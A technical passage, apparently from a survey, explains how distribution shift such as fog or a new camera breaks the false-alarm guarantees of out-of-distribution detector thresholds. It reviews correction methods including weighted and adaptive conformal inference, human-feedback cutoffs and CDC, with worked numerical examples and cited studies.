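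Whether a shift counts as a change in class frequencies or a change within a class depends on how finely the operator divides the classes. Suppose puppies score higher than adult dogs, and their share of the dog pictures grows from 10% to 50%. The distribution of scores for the class "dog" changes, although no single picture looks new. If puppies and adult dogs were separate classes, this would be a change in class frequencies, and thresholds that protect every true class would still work. Splitting the classes does not help with fog unless the validation data contain foggy pictures.

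### How far the acceptance rate can move

Let Fⱼ(s) be the share of class j's inputs that score at most s before the change, and Gⱼ(s) the share afterwards. With the cutoff τⱼ in place, the acceptance rate goes from Fⱼ(τⱼ) to Gⱼ(τⱼ), so it falls by exactly

Fⱼ(τⱼ) − Gⱼ(τⱼ).

This is the gap between the two distribution functions at the cutoff. It cannot exceed the largest gap at any score, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance Dⱼ. Hence

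Gⱼ(τⱼ) ≥ Fⱼ(τⱼ) − Dⱼ,

and the average guarantee of 1 − α weakens to 1 − α − Dⱼ. A high-confidence guarantee weakens by the same amount. The old validation scores contain no information about Dⱼ, which can be as large as 1. If every dog in fog scores above the cutoff, the detector rejects all of them, however many clear pictures went into the validation set.

Suppose the scores of a class follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the cutoff for 95% acceptance is 1.645. If fog raises every score by 0.5, an input passes only if its score in clear weather would have been at most 1.145. This is true of 87.4% of inputs, so false alarms rise from 5% to 12.6%. Fog lowers the share of inputs at or below the cutoff by 7.6 points, but the largest drop, at a score of 0.25, is 19.7 points. The bound uses this largest drop, so its limit on false alarms is 24.7%, almost twice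 the actual rate.

The acceptance rate falls less if only some of the inputs change. If a new camera takes 10% of the dog pictures and all of these score above the cutoff, acceptance falls from 95% to 85.5%. It cannot fall further, because the scores of the other 90% don't change.

Even when the fog raises every class's scores by the same amount, equal acceptance rates can become unequal. For a small rise Δ, the acceptance rate of class j falls by about fⱼ(τⱼ) · Δ, where fⱼ is the density of the class's scores and τⱼ is its cutoff. A class with tightly packed scores has a higher density at its cutoff, so its acceptance rate falls more. If a second class has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, the same rise of 0.5 increases its false alarms from 5% to 26%.

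Per-class thresholds may do better or worse than a single threshold here. In the earlier example, class A made up 80% of the inputs and had a mean score of 0, class B had a mean of 1, and the single threshold was 2.0. The overall false alarm rates are:

| Change | Single threshold | Per-class thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Scores in class A rise by 0.5 | 8.5% | 11.1% |
| Scores in class B rise by 0.5 | 8.0% | 6.5% |

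The single threshold is looser than necessary for class A, so that class's scores can rise somewhat before its true positive rate falls below the target. Per-class thresholds remove this margin by tightening the threshold for class A, and they loosen the threshold for class B, so its scores have more room to rise than before.

If each threshold depends on the predicted class, Fⱼ and Gⱼ must describe the inputs that the classifier assigns to class j. Fog changes these distributions by altering the scores and by making the classifier mislabel more pictures.

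### A bound that uses the actual validation scores

Proposition 2 in Lee, Park and Kang's paper on PLUM, the method that compares detected boxes within groups of similar size and border contact, gives a sharper form of the bound. Their scores are high for familiar objects, so the version here has the sign reversed. For one group, let F̂(t) be the share of the n reference scores above t, and let G(t) be the probability that a new familiar box scores above t. The operator picks the highest false alarm target of interest, α_max, and computes l = ⌊(n + 1) α_max⌋, rounding down. Let t₀ be the l-th highest reference score. Then for every target α up to α_max,

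P(false alarm) ≤ α + δ, where δ is the largest value of G(t) − F̂(t) for t ≥ t₀.

In the proof, the detector has a target α and rejects a box that scores above a cutoff, the m-th highest reference score, where m = ⌊(n + 1) α⌋. At most m − 1 of the n reference scores lie above the cutoff, so their share is at most (m − 1)/n, which is less than α. The true probability of rejection exceeds that share by at most δ.

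The proof makes no assumption about where the reference scores come from. Because it uses the actual scores rather than an underlying distribution, δ covers sampling error as well as a shift in the inputs. δ also includes only gaps that increase false alarms, and only at cutoffs the operator might use. In the fog example, with a large validation set and α_max = 10%, δ is 11.7 points, so the bound on the false alarm rate for a 5% target is 16.7%. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance gives a bound of 24.7%, and the true rate is 12.6%.

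An operator can estimate δ only from familiar inputs collected under the new conditions, and so cannot use the bound to predict the damage from a shift before it happens.

### When the scores fall

A shift can also lower the scores. A camera that smooths away detail might make all pictures, including those of unknown objects, look more ordinary to the network. The next table uses the example from the first section, with 1,000 ID inputs, 100 outliers with a mean score of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and a cutoff of 1.645:

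| Change in all scores | False alarms | Outliers missed | Total rejections | Outliers among the rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 25 | 125 | 60% |
| Rise by 0.5 | 126 | 18 | 208 | 39% |
| Fall by 0.5 | 16 | 33 | 83 | 81% |

When scores rise, the reviewers notice the extra work. When they fall, the detector misses 33 outliers instead of 25, but it seems to have improved because the reviewers get a third fewer cases and a larger share of these are real outliers. Checking the acceptance rate against the guarantee wouldn't reveal the problem either, since the guarantee sets only a minimum, which 98.4% satisfies.

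If only the ID scores fall, the old cutoff produces fewer false alarms than allowed and still misses 25 outliers. Recomputing the cutoff from the new scores would set it to 1.145, and the detector would then miss only 18.

### Thresholds set on training-side data

The preprint *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) measured how far thresholds drift in 96 settings, which combine image, text and document feature extractors with different in-distribution and out-of-distribution datasets. It scored each input by its distance to its nearest neighbours among stored features and aimed for a false alarm rate of 10%. Thresholds set on training-side in-distribution data gave a rate of 19.4% on the test data, while thresholds set on held-out test data gave 10.0%, so the quantile rule itself worked. Every family of feature extractors exceeded the target, with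 average rates from 1.3 to 2.2 times as high.

The cause was a change in the spread of the features. Balachandran had rescaled them so that each dimension had a variance of 1 on the training data, but the variances differed on the test data. A distance adds up squared deviations over all dimensions, so it grows when the variances grow, even if the mean doesn't change. With 100 independent, normally distributed dimensions, a 10% rise in every variance increases false alarms from 5% to about 18% when the score is the distance from the mean.

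This explains why recentring, which shifts the old data to the new mean, closed none of the gap. Correcting both the mean and the variance, using their true test values, closed about 75% of it, which would leave a false alarm rate of about 12%. The same correction closed only about 38% of the gap when the mean and variance were estimated from the incoming data.

Several settings use CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, whose training and test images come from the same collection, so the 19.4% can't be attributed to a new camera or hospital. In those settings, a more likely explanation is that the network and the rescaling fit the training images more closely than new ones. There are also fewer than 96 independent tests, because settings that differ only in their outliers share the familiar data that determine the false alarm rate.

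Training-side data do not always cause extra false alarms. PLUM's reference boxes come from images the object detector was trained on, but not from those used to compute the class means. Lee, Park and Kang compared each group's false alarm rate with the range expected if reference and new boxes were exchangeable, making 93 comparisons across two object detectors and three target levels. No rate was above its 95% range and 23 were below, whereas chance alone would put a total of about five above or below. For Faster R-CNN on PASCAL-VOC, the largest δ of any group was 3.0 points. The bound for a 5% target is therefore 8.0%, and the highest measured rate was 7.5%.

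### New users and new hospitals

A change of users had a larger effect in a study of detectors that screen prompts to language models, where the familiar inputs form a single class, ordinary prompts. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set cutoffs that gave a 5% false alarm rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and applied them to 500 ordinary prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's internal representation in the language model with those of stored examples. Its false alarm rates on four language models were 11.6%, 23.6%, 25.2% and 27.2%.

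Chance cannot explain rates this high. According to Tehabsim and colleagues, a threshold set from 200 prompts would keep the measured rate below about 9% in 95% of cases if curated and real prompts were exchangeable. Thresholds set from equally small samples of real users' prompts also gave fewer false alarms than those set from Dolly. Part of the gap comes from the score itself, because MTK's stored examples include other Dolly prompts. New Dolly prompts resemble these and get low scores, so the threshold is too low for prompts from other sources. Holding out individual prompts does not prevent this when they come from the same source as the stored examples.

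Another detector in the study, HiddenDetect, had the opposite problem on one of the four models, where its false alarm rate was 2.6%, about half the target.

In medicine, Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, followed fixed thresholds from one cancer centre to scans from elsewhere. Their model outlines the liver on CT scans, and the detector should flag outlines that need major corrections. They set each threshold on 400 patients to get the best balance between caught failures and false alarms, so the target was not a fixed acceptance rate. They then tested it on 400 other internal patients and on 100 patients from 69 external sites. The table gives the share of good outlines that the detector accepted:

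| Score | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80% | 52% |
| Energy | 85% | 60% |
| Softmax with adjusted temperature | 96% | 83% |
| Variation among five networks | 63% | 54% |
| Overlap of the five networks' outlines | 77% | 76% |
| Agreement of the outlines' surfaces | 88% | 77% |

With the softmax score, false alarms rose from 20% to 48% of good outlines. The model worked as well as before, and readers' ratings of its outlines averaged 4.47 out of 5 on internal scans and 4.49 on external ones. The external patients were younger and their scans came from 31 scanner models instead of about ten, so the study can't separate the effect of the equipment from that of the patients. With only 95 good external outlines, each external rate is also uncertain by about 7 to 10 percentage points. But the false alarm rate hardly changed with the overlap score, so the amount of drift depends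 on the score as well as on the shift.

None of these studies reports acceptance by object class. Octadion and colleagues applied cutoffs from clean ImageNet images to 15 types of corrupted image, but they treat this as a stress test and make no claim about coverage on the corrupted images.

### Should the detector accept a dog in fog?

So far, we have counted every rejected object from a known class as a false alarm. Researchers disagree about whether it should count as one when the object's appearance has changed. They call such a change covariate shift, and the arrival of new classes semantic shift.

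*COOkeD* (2025) limits OOD detection to new classes and treats changed images of known classes as ID, because the classifier should be able to classify them. Full-spectrum benchmarks apply this view. They add covariate-shifted images to the ordinary ID images, and the detector has to accept both while rejecting new classes (*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2026).

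The opposing argument is that a network's output may be unreliable on changed images even when they show a known class. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) therefore tests how well detectors identify covariate-shifted images. Separating foggy images of dogs from clear ones improves a score's result on this benchmark but worsens it on a full-spectrum one.

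*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) describes a range from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible, with no generally accepted line between them. It favours rejecting images outside the conditions in which the model is reliable. In medical imaging, privacy rules and the difficulty of acquiring images often prevent developers from collecting training data with every artefact, so they cannot always train the model to cope instead. Li and colleagues see a conflict between making predictions robust and using them to detect changes. Developers choose architectures and alter training images to keep predictions the same under mild changes, and the better this works, the less the predictions can reveal those changes. Li and colleagues suspect that many users would prefer a model that copes with mild shifts to one that merely detects them.

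Averly and Chao, in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose that the detector should accept a photo of a dog in fog if the classifier labels it correctly and reject it otherwise. The same photo can then be acceptable for one classifier and not for another. The detector should also reject misclassified images from the original distribution.

They tested several ImageNet classifiers with the softmax score and a single threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary ImageNet images. ImageNetV2 is a newer collection gathered in a similar way, ImageNet-R shows the classes in other styles, and ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because classifiers confidently got them wrong. CLIP models learned from a much more varied set of images. The table shows the share of images accepted, followed by the share classified correctly:

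| Images | ResNet-50 | CLIP ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 93.9%, 72.4% | 95.4%, 59.5% | 94.6%, 75.8% |
| Sketches | 65.7%, 24.1% | 78.4%, 35.5% | 87.4%, 59.6% |
| ImageNet-R | 71.6%, 36.2% | 92.3%, 60.6% | 96.1%, 87.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 81.5%, 0.0% | 89.5%, 22.8% | 91.2%, 70.7% |

On sketches, acceptance for the ordinary ResNet-50 falls from 95% to 65.7%. In a full-spectrum benchmark, the 34.3% of sketches that the detector rejects count as false alarms. But the network classifies only 24.1% of the sketches correctly, so the detector accepts at least 41.6% of all sketches with a wrong label. By Averly and Chao's standard, it rejects too few sketches, and all of its acceptances on ImageNet-A, 81.5% of the images, are mistakes.

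Averly and Chao also apply this view to the threshold, which in most of their experiments accepts 95% of the correctly classified ID images. These images tend to look more familiar than misclassified ones, so the threshold is stricter, and all five detection methods they tried with ResNet-50 missed fewer outliers. An operator with labeled validation inputs can do the same for each class by taking the quantile over only the correctly classified ones. The rank proof then applies to new inputs of that class that the classifier gets right.

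For example, suppose that 90% of a class's inputs are correctly classified, with scores centred on 0, and 10% are misclassified, with scores centred on 1.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. Setting the cutoff using only the correctly classified inputs lowers it from 2.02 to 1.645. The missed detection rate for the outliers from the earlier example falls from 31% to 25%, but the detector rejects 8.9% of the whole class, including 44% of the misclassified inputs.

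The three positions give different readings of the same drop in acceptance. Suppose that 1,000 pictures of dogs arrive in fog and the classifier labels 600 correctly. The detector accepts 560 of these and 140 of the other 400, so acceptance is 70% instead of 95%:

| Position | Should be rejected | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every known object | None | 300 of 1,000 | – |
| Detect every shift | All 1,000 | – | 700 of 1,000 |
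| Reject what the classifier gets wrong | 400 | 40 of 600 | 140 of 400 |

If the operator wants to accept every dog, the cutoff is too strict and has to rise. Raising it until 95% of the foggy pictures pass would let in 250 more, but only 40 of the rejected pictures have the right label, so at least 210 of the additional dogs would pass labeled as another class.

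## Can the thresholds be corrected after deployment?

Once fog or a new camera has changed the scores of familiar inputs, the old validation scores no longer give the right cutoff. How an operator can correct it depends on whether they know exactly how the inputs changed, know which past inputs were actually familiar, or have only the scores of incoming inputs.

### Weighting the old scores

Let the weight w(x) be the density of ID inputs at x in deployment divided by their density at x in the validation data. Suppose 10% of the validation pictures and 50% of the deployed ID pictures show fog, and nothing else has changed. A foggy picture then has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and a clear one has a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56.

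Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each validation score the weight of its input. For an OOD detector, the cutoff for a new input x is the smallest validation score s for which

total weight of scores ≤ s is at least (1 − α) · (total weight of all validation scores + w(x)).

The formula resembles the one for label shift, but the weight now depends on the input itself instead of its class.

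The proof extends the argument by ranks. Imagine the n validation inputs and the new ID input in one unordered pile. Without a shift, each has a chance of 1/(n + 1) of being the new one. With a shift, input i has the chance

w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + w(x₂) + … + w(xₙ₊₁)),

and the weighted quantile covers at least 1 − α of this probability. A constant factor in the weights cancels, so the same w(x) also works within each predicted class.

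As with label shift, large weights reduce the amount of usable data. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

(w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ))² / (w(x₁)² + … + w(xₙ)²).

In the fog example, the 1,000 validation pictures set the threshold about as precisely as 360 equally weighted ones would, because the 100 foggy pictures carry half of the total weight. The standard deviation of the acceptance rate rises from 0.7 to roughly 1.1 percentage points.

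Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, with a 90% target and an artificial shift. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary prediction intervals contained the true value 82.2% of the time on average, and weighted ones 90.8%. The weighted results varied more between splits, by about as much as expected from the smaller effective sample size. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows how to get a high-confidence guarantee by taking a higher weighted quantile. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) studies how the coverage varies between validation sets in large samples, without assuming that the weights have an upper limit.

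In practice, the operator has to estimate w(x). Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and use the odds it assigns to "new" as the weight. In their test this worked as well as the true weights, with an average coverage of 91.0%, but all their new data came from the population of interest. A deployed stream also contains outliers, which get very large weights because they look least like the old inputs. If w(x) exceeds a share α of the total weight, no validation score satisfies the formula, and the detector automatically accepts the input. With 1,000 validation inputs of average weight 1 and α = 5%, this happens whenever w(x) exceeds 53, so the detector would accept the most unusual inputs.

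It is safer to estimate the ratio from a known cause of the shift. Tibshirani and colleagues note that if a simple variable causes the shift, the ratio for that variable is enough. An operator who knows which camera took each picture can compare the cameras' shares among familiar inputs before and after the shift. But if the validation set contains no pictures from a new camera, there are no scores to reweight for that camera.

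### Adjusting the target as labels arrive

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, need no density ratio, but they assume that the right answer becomes known after every prediction. For a detector, this means that someone determines whether each input was familiar. Let errₜ be 1 if the detector rejects the t-th familiar input and 0 if it accepts it. The detector sets its cutoff with a working target αₜ and updates this target after each familiar input:

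αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Gibbs and Candès use a step size γ of 0.005. With α = 5%, a false alarm lowers the working target by 0.475 percentage points, which loosens the cutoff. Each accepted familiar input raises the target by 0.025 points, so nineteen acceptances cancel one false alarm.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. If αₜ falls below 0, the cutoff becomes infinite, the detector accepts everything, and αₜ rises again. The opposite happens above 1, so αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. The sum of all updates is therefore limited too, and after T familiar inputs

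|average of errₜ − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

If the working target starts at 5%, the bound is 1.9 points after 10,000 familiar inputs and 0.19 points after 100,000. It holds for any sequence of inputs, even one an adversary chooses.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on votes in about 3,000 US counties in the 2020 election, ordered by time zone. A fixed method fell well short of its 90% target when the time zone changed, but the adaptive one stayed close to 90% over stretches of 300 counties.

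The bound limits only the long-run average. If fog lasts for a tenth of the time, a false alarm rate of 32% in fog and 2% in clear weather still averages 5%. With a larger γ, the cutoff adapts faster to such changes but is less stable. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a closely related method that moves the cutoff itself. With a constant step size, its acceptance probability keeps swinging close to 0% and close to 100% on an endless stream, even if the inputs never change. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the probability settles at 1 − α, but small steps make the detector slow to respond to the next shift. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter stretches without requiring the size of the shift to be known, though it assumes that coverage changes smoothly with the target.

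Like the overall rate under a single threshold, this average can be low even when one class has many false alarms. An operator can avoid this by keeping a separate αₜ for each predicted class, but each αₜ is then updated using only the inputs predicted to be in its class.

Reviewers normally see only rejected inputs, so the main practical obstacle is getting labels for accepted ones. One shortcut is to treat every accepted input as familiar. If accepted outliers make up 2% of the inputs counted as familiar, the long-run false alarm rate becomes 5%/0.98, or 5.1%, instead of 5%.

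### Limiting missed outliers with human checks

Other methods use human labels to control missed detections instead of false alarms. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) uses "false positive rate" to mean the missed detection rate, which is the share of outliers accepted. Its method keeps this rate below a limit such as 5% and accepts as many familiar inputs as that limit allows, but it sets no limit on false alarms.

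People label every rejected input and a random share p of the accepted ones, 20% in the experiments. An outlier found among the accepted inputs stands for 1/p = 5 outliers. If reviewers find 90 outliers among the rejected inputs and 2 in the spot checks, the detector has missed an estimated 10 out of 100. Vishwakarma and colleagues then choose the loosest cutoff for which this estimate plus a margin ψ stays below the limit, where

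ψ = √( (3c/N) · [2 log log(3cN/2) + log(2L/δ)] ).

Here N is the number of outliers found, L the number of candidate cutoffs and δ the tolerated chance of failure. The factor c is 1 − β + β/p², where β is the share of the N outliers found by spot checks. With p = 20%, c is 1 if all N outliers came from rejected inputs, and 2.2 if 5% came from spot checks. Checking fewer accepted inputs saves work but widens the margin. The bound holds for all cutoffs and all times at once, so the operator can move the cutoff after every label.

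The detector starts by rejecting everything, and people label all inputs until the margin ψ is small enough. With 1,000 candidate cutoffs and δ = 20%, the formula requires about 16,600 outliers to bring ψ down to 5 percentage points. Vishwakarma and colleagues used smaller constants in their experiments. They tuned these on simulated coin tosses, and the proof does not cover them. With the smaller constants, the detector could start accepting inputs after people had labeled 1,770 of them when 20% of the stream were outliers, and 14,167 when 2.5% were. Both totals include about 354 outliers.

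Limiting missed outliers can cause many more false alarms. In the simulated stream, ID and OOD scores have means 11.5 apart and a standard deviation of 4. A cutoff that accepts 95% of ID inputs misses 10.9% of outliers. Reducing the miss rate to 5% raises the share of ID inputs rejected from 5% to 10.9%. With CIFAR-10 and a nearest-neighbour score, the usual fixed cutoff also far exceeded the 5% limit on missed outliers, while the adaptive cutoff stayed below it. Without the margin ψ, the adaptive cutoff exceeded the limit too.

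The proof assumes that the kind of outlier doesn't change. When it does, Vishwakarma and colleagues use only the most recent outliers (the last 5,000 in one test). A shorter window adapts faster but leaves a wider margin. A change in the familiar inputs doesn't affect the missed detection rate, so the method would not move the cutoff even if the detector rejected many dogs in fog.

Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, also retrain the score on outliers that people identify. A small network learns to separate these from stored ID data, and the operator then sets the cutoff for the new score with a similar margin. On CIFAR-10, starting from the energy score, ASAT eventually had an acceptance rate more than 40% higher than the version with a fixed score, and missed detections remained below the 5% limit as long as the outliers stayed the same. When the outliers changed from photographs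 of places to CIFAR-100 objects, ASAT at first exceeded the limit by more than the fixed score did, because it had specialised in the earlier outliers.

Yamada and colleagues prove their guarantee only for a variant that estimates the missed detection rate from outliers found after the current score was trained. Their experiments use all outliers, including those that trained the score, which breaks the rule that the cutoff and the score must use separate data. The good results are therefore evidence for the version they tested, but the proof doesn't cover it. Yamada and colleagues also assume that reviewers make no mistakes, and they leave changes such as noise or lower resolution to future work.

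### Correcting the cutoff without labels

Recomputing a cutoff from recently accepted inputs requires no labels, but it makes the cutoff stricter each time. The original cutoff rejects the 5% of familiar inputs with the highest scores, so the 95% quantile of the remaining familiar scores accepts only 90.25% of familiar inputs. After ten updates, the detector accepts 57% of them.

Balachandran measured a similar feedback loop in detectors that store presumed outliers and score new inputs by how similar they are to the stored ones. In streams where outliers came in bursts and made up at most 10% of inputs, more than 90% of the inputs stored as outliers were familiar, and the AUROC fell by 0.163 on average.

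Balachandran's own method, CDC (certified decontaminated calibration), avoids this loop because it uses all recent inputs, whether accepted or rejected. If a share π of the stream are outliers, it works as follows:

1. Compute a conformal p-value for each of the last n inputs, using the old validation scores.
2. Estimate π from the p-values above 0.5. Half of the familiar inputs should have such a p-value and outliers should rarely have one, so the estimate is 1 − 2 · (share of p-values above 0.5).
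3. Add a margin of 2√(log(2/η)/(2n)) to get an upper estimate π_up, where η is the tolerated chance of failure.
4. Set the cutoff at the quantile 1 − α(1 − π_up) + ε of the recent scores, where ε = √(log(2/η)/(2n)) + 1/n allows for sampling error.
5. Use this cutoff for the next batch of inputs, then repeat.

The cutoff rejects at most a share α(1 − π_up) of the stream. Even if every rejected input were familiar, the false alarm rate would be at most

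α(1 − π_up) / (1 − π) ≤ α,

as long as π_up is at least π. For example, with α = 10% and π = 5%, the detector may reject 95 of 1,000 inputs, and 950 of the 1,000 are familiar.

Balachandran tested CDC in 1,695 cases where the old threshold raised clearly too many false alarms and at most 10% of the stream were outliers. With a 10% target, the mean false alarm rate was 4.2% and the highest was 7.5%. Much of the gap to the target comes from the worst-case assumption. If the detector in the example rejects all 50 outliers, only 45 of its 95 rejections are false alarms, a rate of 4.7% even without the sampling margins. The median detection rate was 67% of the rate achieved with a threshold set on labelled test data, and 63% in a repeat with new random seeds.

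### Testing CDC's assumptions

The estimate of π is too low if many outliers have p-values above 0.5, or if the scores of familiar inputs have fallen since validation. Rising scores raise the estimate, because they lower the p-values of familiar inputs and make CDC count some of those inputs as outliers. All 1,695 cases had a false alarm rate of at least 12% with the old threshold, which favours cases where scores had risen. The tests therefore provide little evidence about a camera that lowers the scores.

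Still, underestimating π does limited damage. If π is 10% and CDC estimates 0, the bound on false alarms rises only from 10% to 11.1%. An operator who doesn't trust the estimate can replace π_up with the largest outlier share the system has to handle, and the guarantee then needs no assumption about what outliers look like.

The recent inputs must also be independent draws from the same mixture as the next batch. Balachandran proves a version of the result for inputs that arrive in bursts. However, for 4,000 inputs in bursts of up to 100, the margin grows to about 40 percentage points, so no inputs can be rejected. In the tests, the ordinary margin was enough for bursts, with a mean false alarm rate of 4.1%.

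CDC has a bigger weakness when outliers are common. If α = 10% and half of the stream is outliers, it can reject at most 5% of all inputs, and so at most a tenth of the outliers.

### Drifted inputs and outliers can look the same

Some loss of detection is unavoidable without labels. Balachandran proves this with two situations that produce identical streams. Take an old cutoff that 10% of familiar scores exceed, and let π be 5%:

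- In world A, there are no outliers, but the familiar inputs have changed. For 5% of them, the scores now follow the distribution of the old scores above the cutoff.
- In world B, the familiar inputs are unchanged, but 5% of the stream are outliers whose scores follow that same distribution.

In both worlds, 95 + 50 = 145 of 1,000 inputs score above the old cutoff. In world A all 145 are familiar, so a detector that keeps false alarms at 10% can reject only 100 of them, or 69%. The scores are the same in world B, so the detector sets the same cutoff there. The outliers are spread over the 145 inputs in the same way as the familiar ones, so the detector catches 69% of the outliers too. Someone who knew they were in world B could keep the old cutoff and catch all the outliers.

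In general, a detector without labels that keeps false alarms at α in world A catches at most a share

α / (π + α(1 − π))

of the outliers in world B. The ceiling drops quickly as outliers become more common:

| Outlier share π | Ceiling at α = 10% | Ceiling at α = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 84% |
| 5% | 69% | 51% |
| 10% | 53% | 34% |

CDC's 67% and the ceiling of 69% are not directly comparable, although Balachandran notes that they are close. The ceiling applies to outliers that score exactly like the most unusual familiar inputs, and the benchmark outliers were easier to separate than that. At an outlier share of 5%, CDC's median was 75%, above the ceiling. Part of CDC's remaining loss comes from the sampling margins, which more data would reduce.

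A few labels can distinguish the two worlds. In world B, 50 of the 145 high-scoring inputs are outliers, so if reviewers check ten of them at random, the chance of finding no outlier is only about 1.5%.

### The cost for each class

An operator who corrects each class separately needs enough data in every class. The following figures are for a 5% target, which limits false alarms in three of the methods and missed outliers in the human-feedback method:

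| Method | Data needed in each class | What this achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted quantile, with the weights from the fog example | 164 validation inputs | An effective sample of 59 |
| Adaptive target, γ = 0.005 | 9,550 familiar inputs with known status | Average false alarm rate within 2 points of the target |
| Human feedback, tuned constants | About 354 identified outliers | The detector can start accepting inputs |
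| CDC, with π estimated at 5% and η = 5% | About 1,030 recent inputs | The detector can start rejecting inputs |

CDC needs about 40,000 recent inputs per class before it can reject 4% of them. The problem with human feedback is that outliers tend to land in a few classes. A class that receives almost no outliers never reaches 354 of them, so people would have to keep labelling every input the classifier assigns to it.

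Monitoring is costly as well. To measure the acceptance rate of one class to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence, when the true rate is near 95%, takes about

1.96² · 0.95 · 0.05 / 0.02² ≈ 456

labelled ID inputs from that class, or 45,600 for 100 classes. The sample has to include accepted and rejected inputs in their natural proportions. If reviewers looked only at accepted inputs, every familiar input they found would be an accepted one, and the rate would come out as 100%. If they label all rejected inputs and a random share p of the accepted ones, each labelled accepted input has to count 1/p times.

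Setting a new cutoff can require fewer labels than measuring the old one this precisely. Using the highest of 59 scores as the cutoff again gives 95% confidence of accepting at least 95% of a class, provided that the 59 familiar inputs are new and drawn from both accepted and rejected inputs. This method needs no density ratio or assumption about the shift, but such a loose cutoff misses more outliers, and 59 examples of a rare class are hard to find. Reviewers could search only among inputs that the classifier assigns to the class, but the sample would then leave out the members it mislabels.
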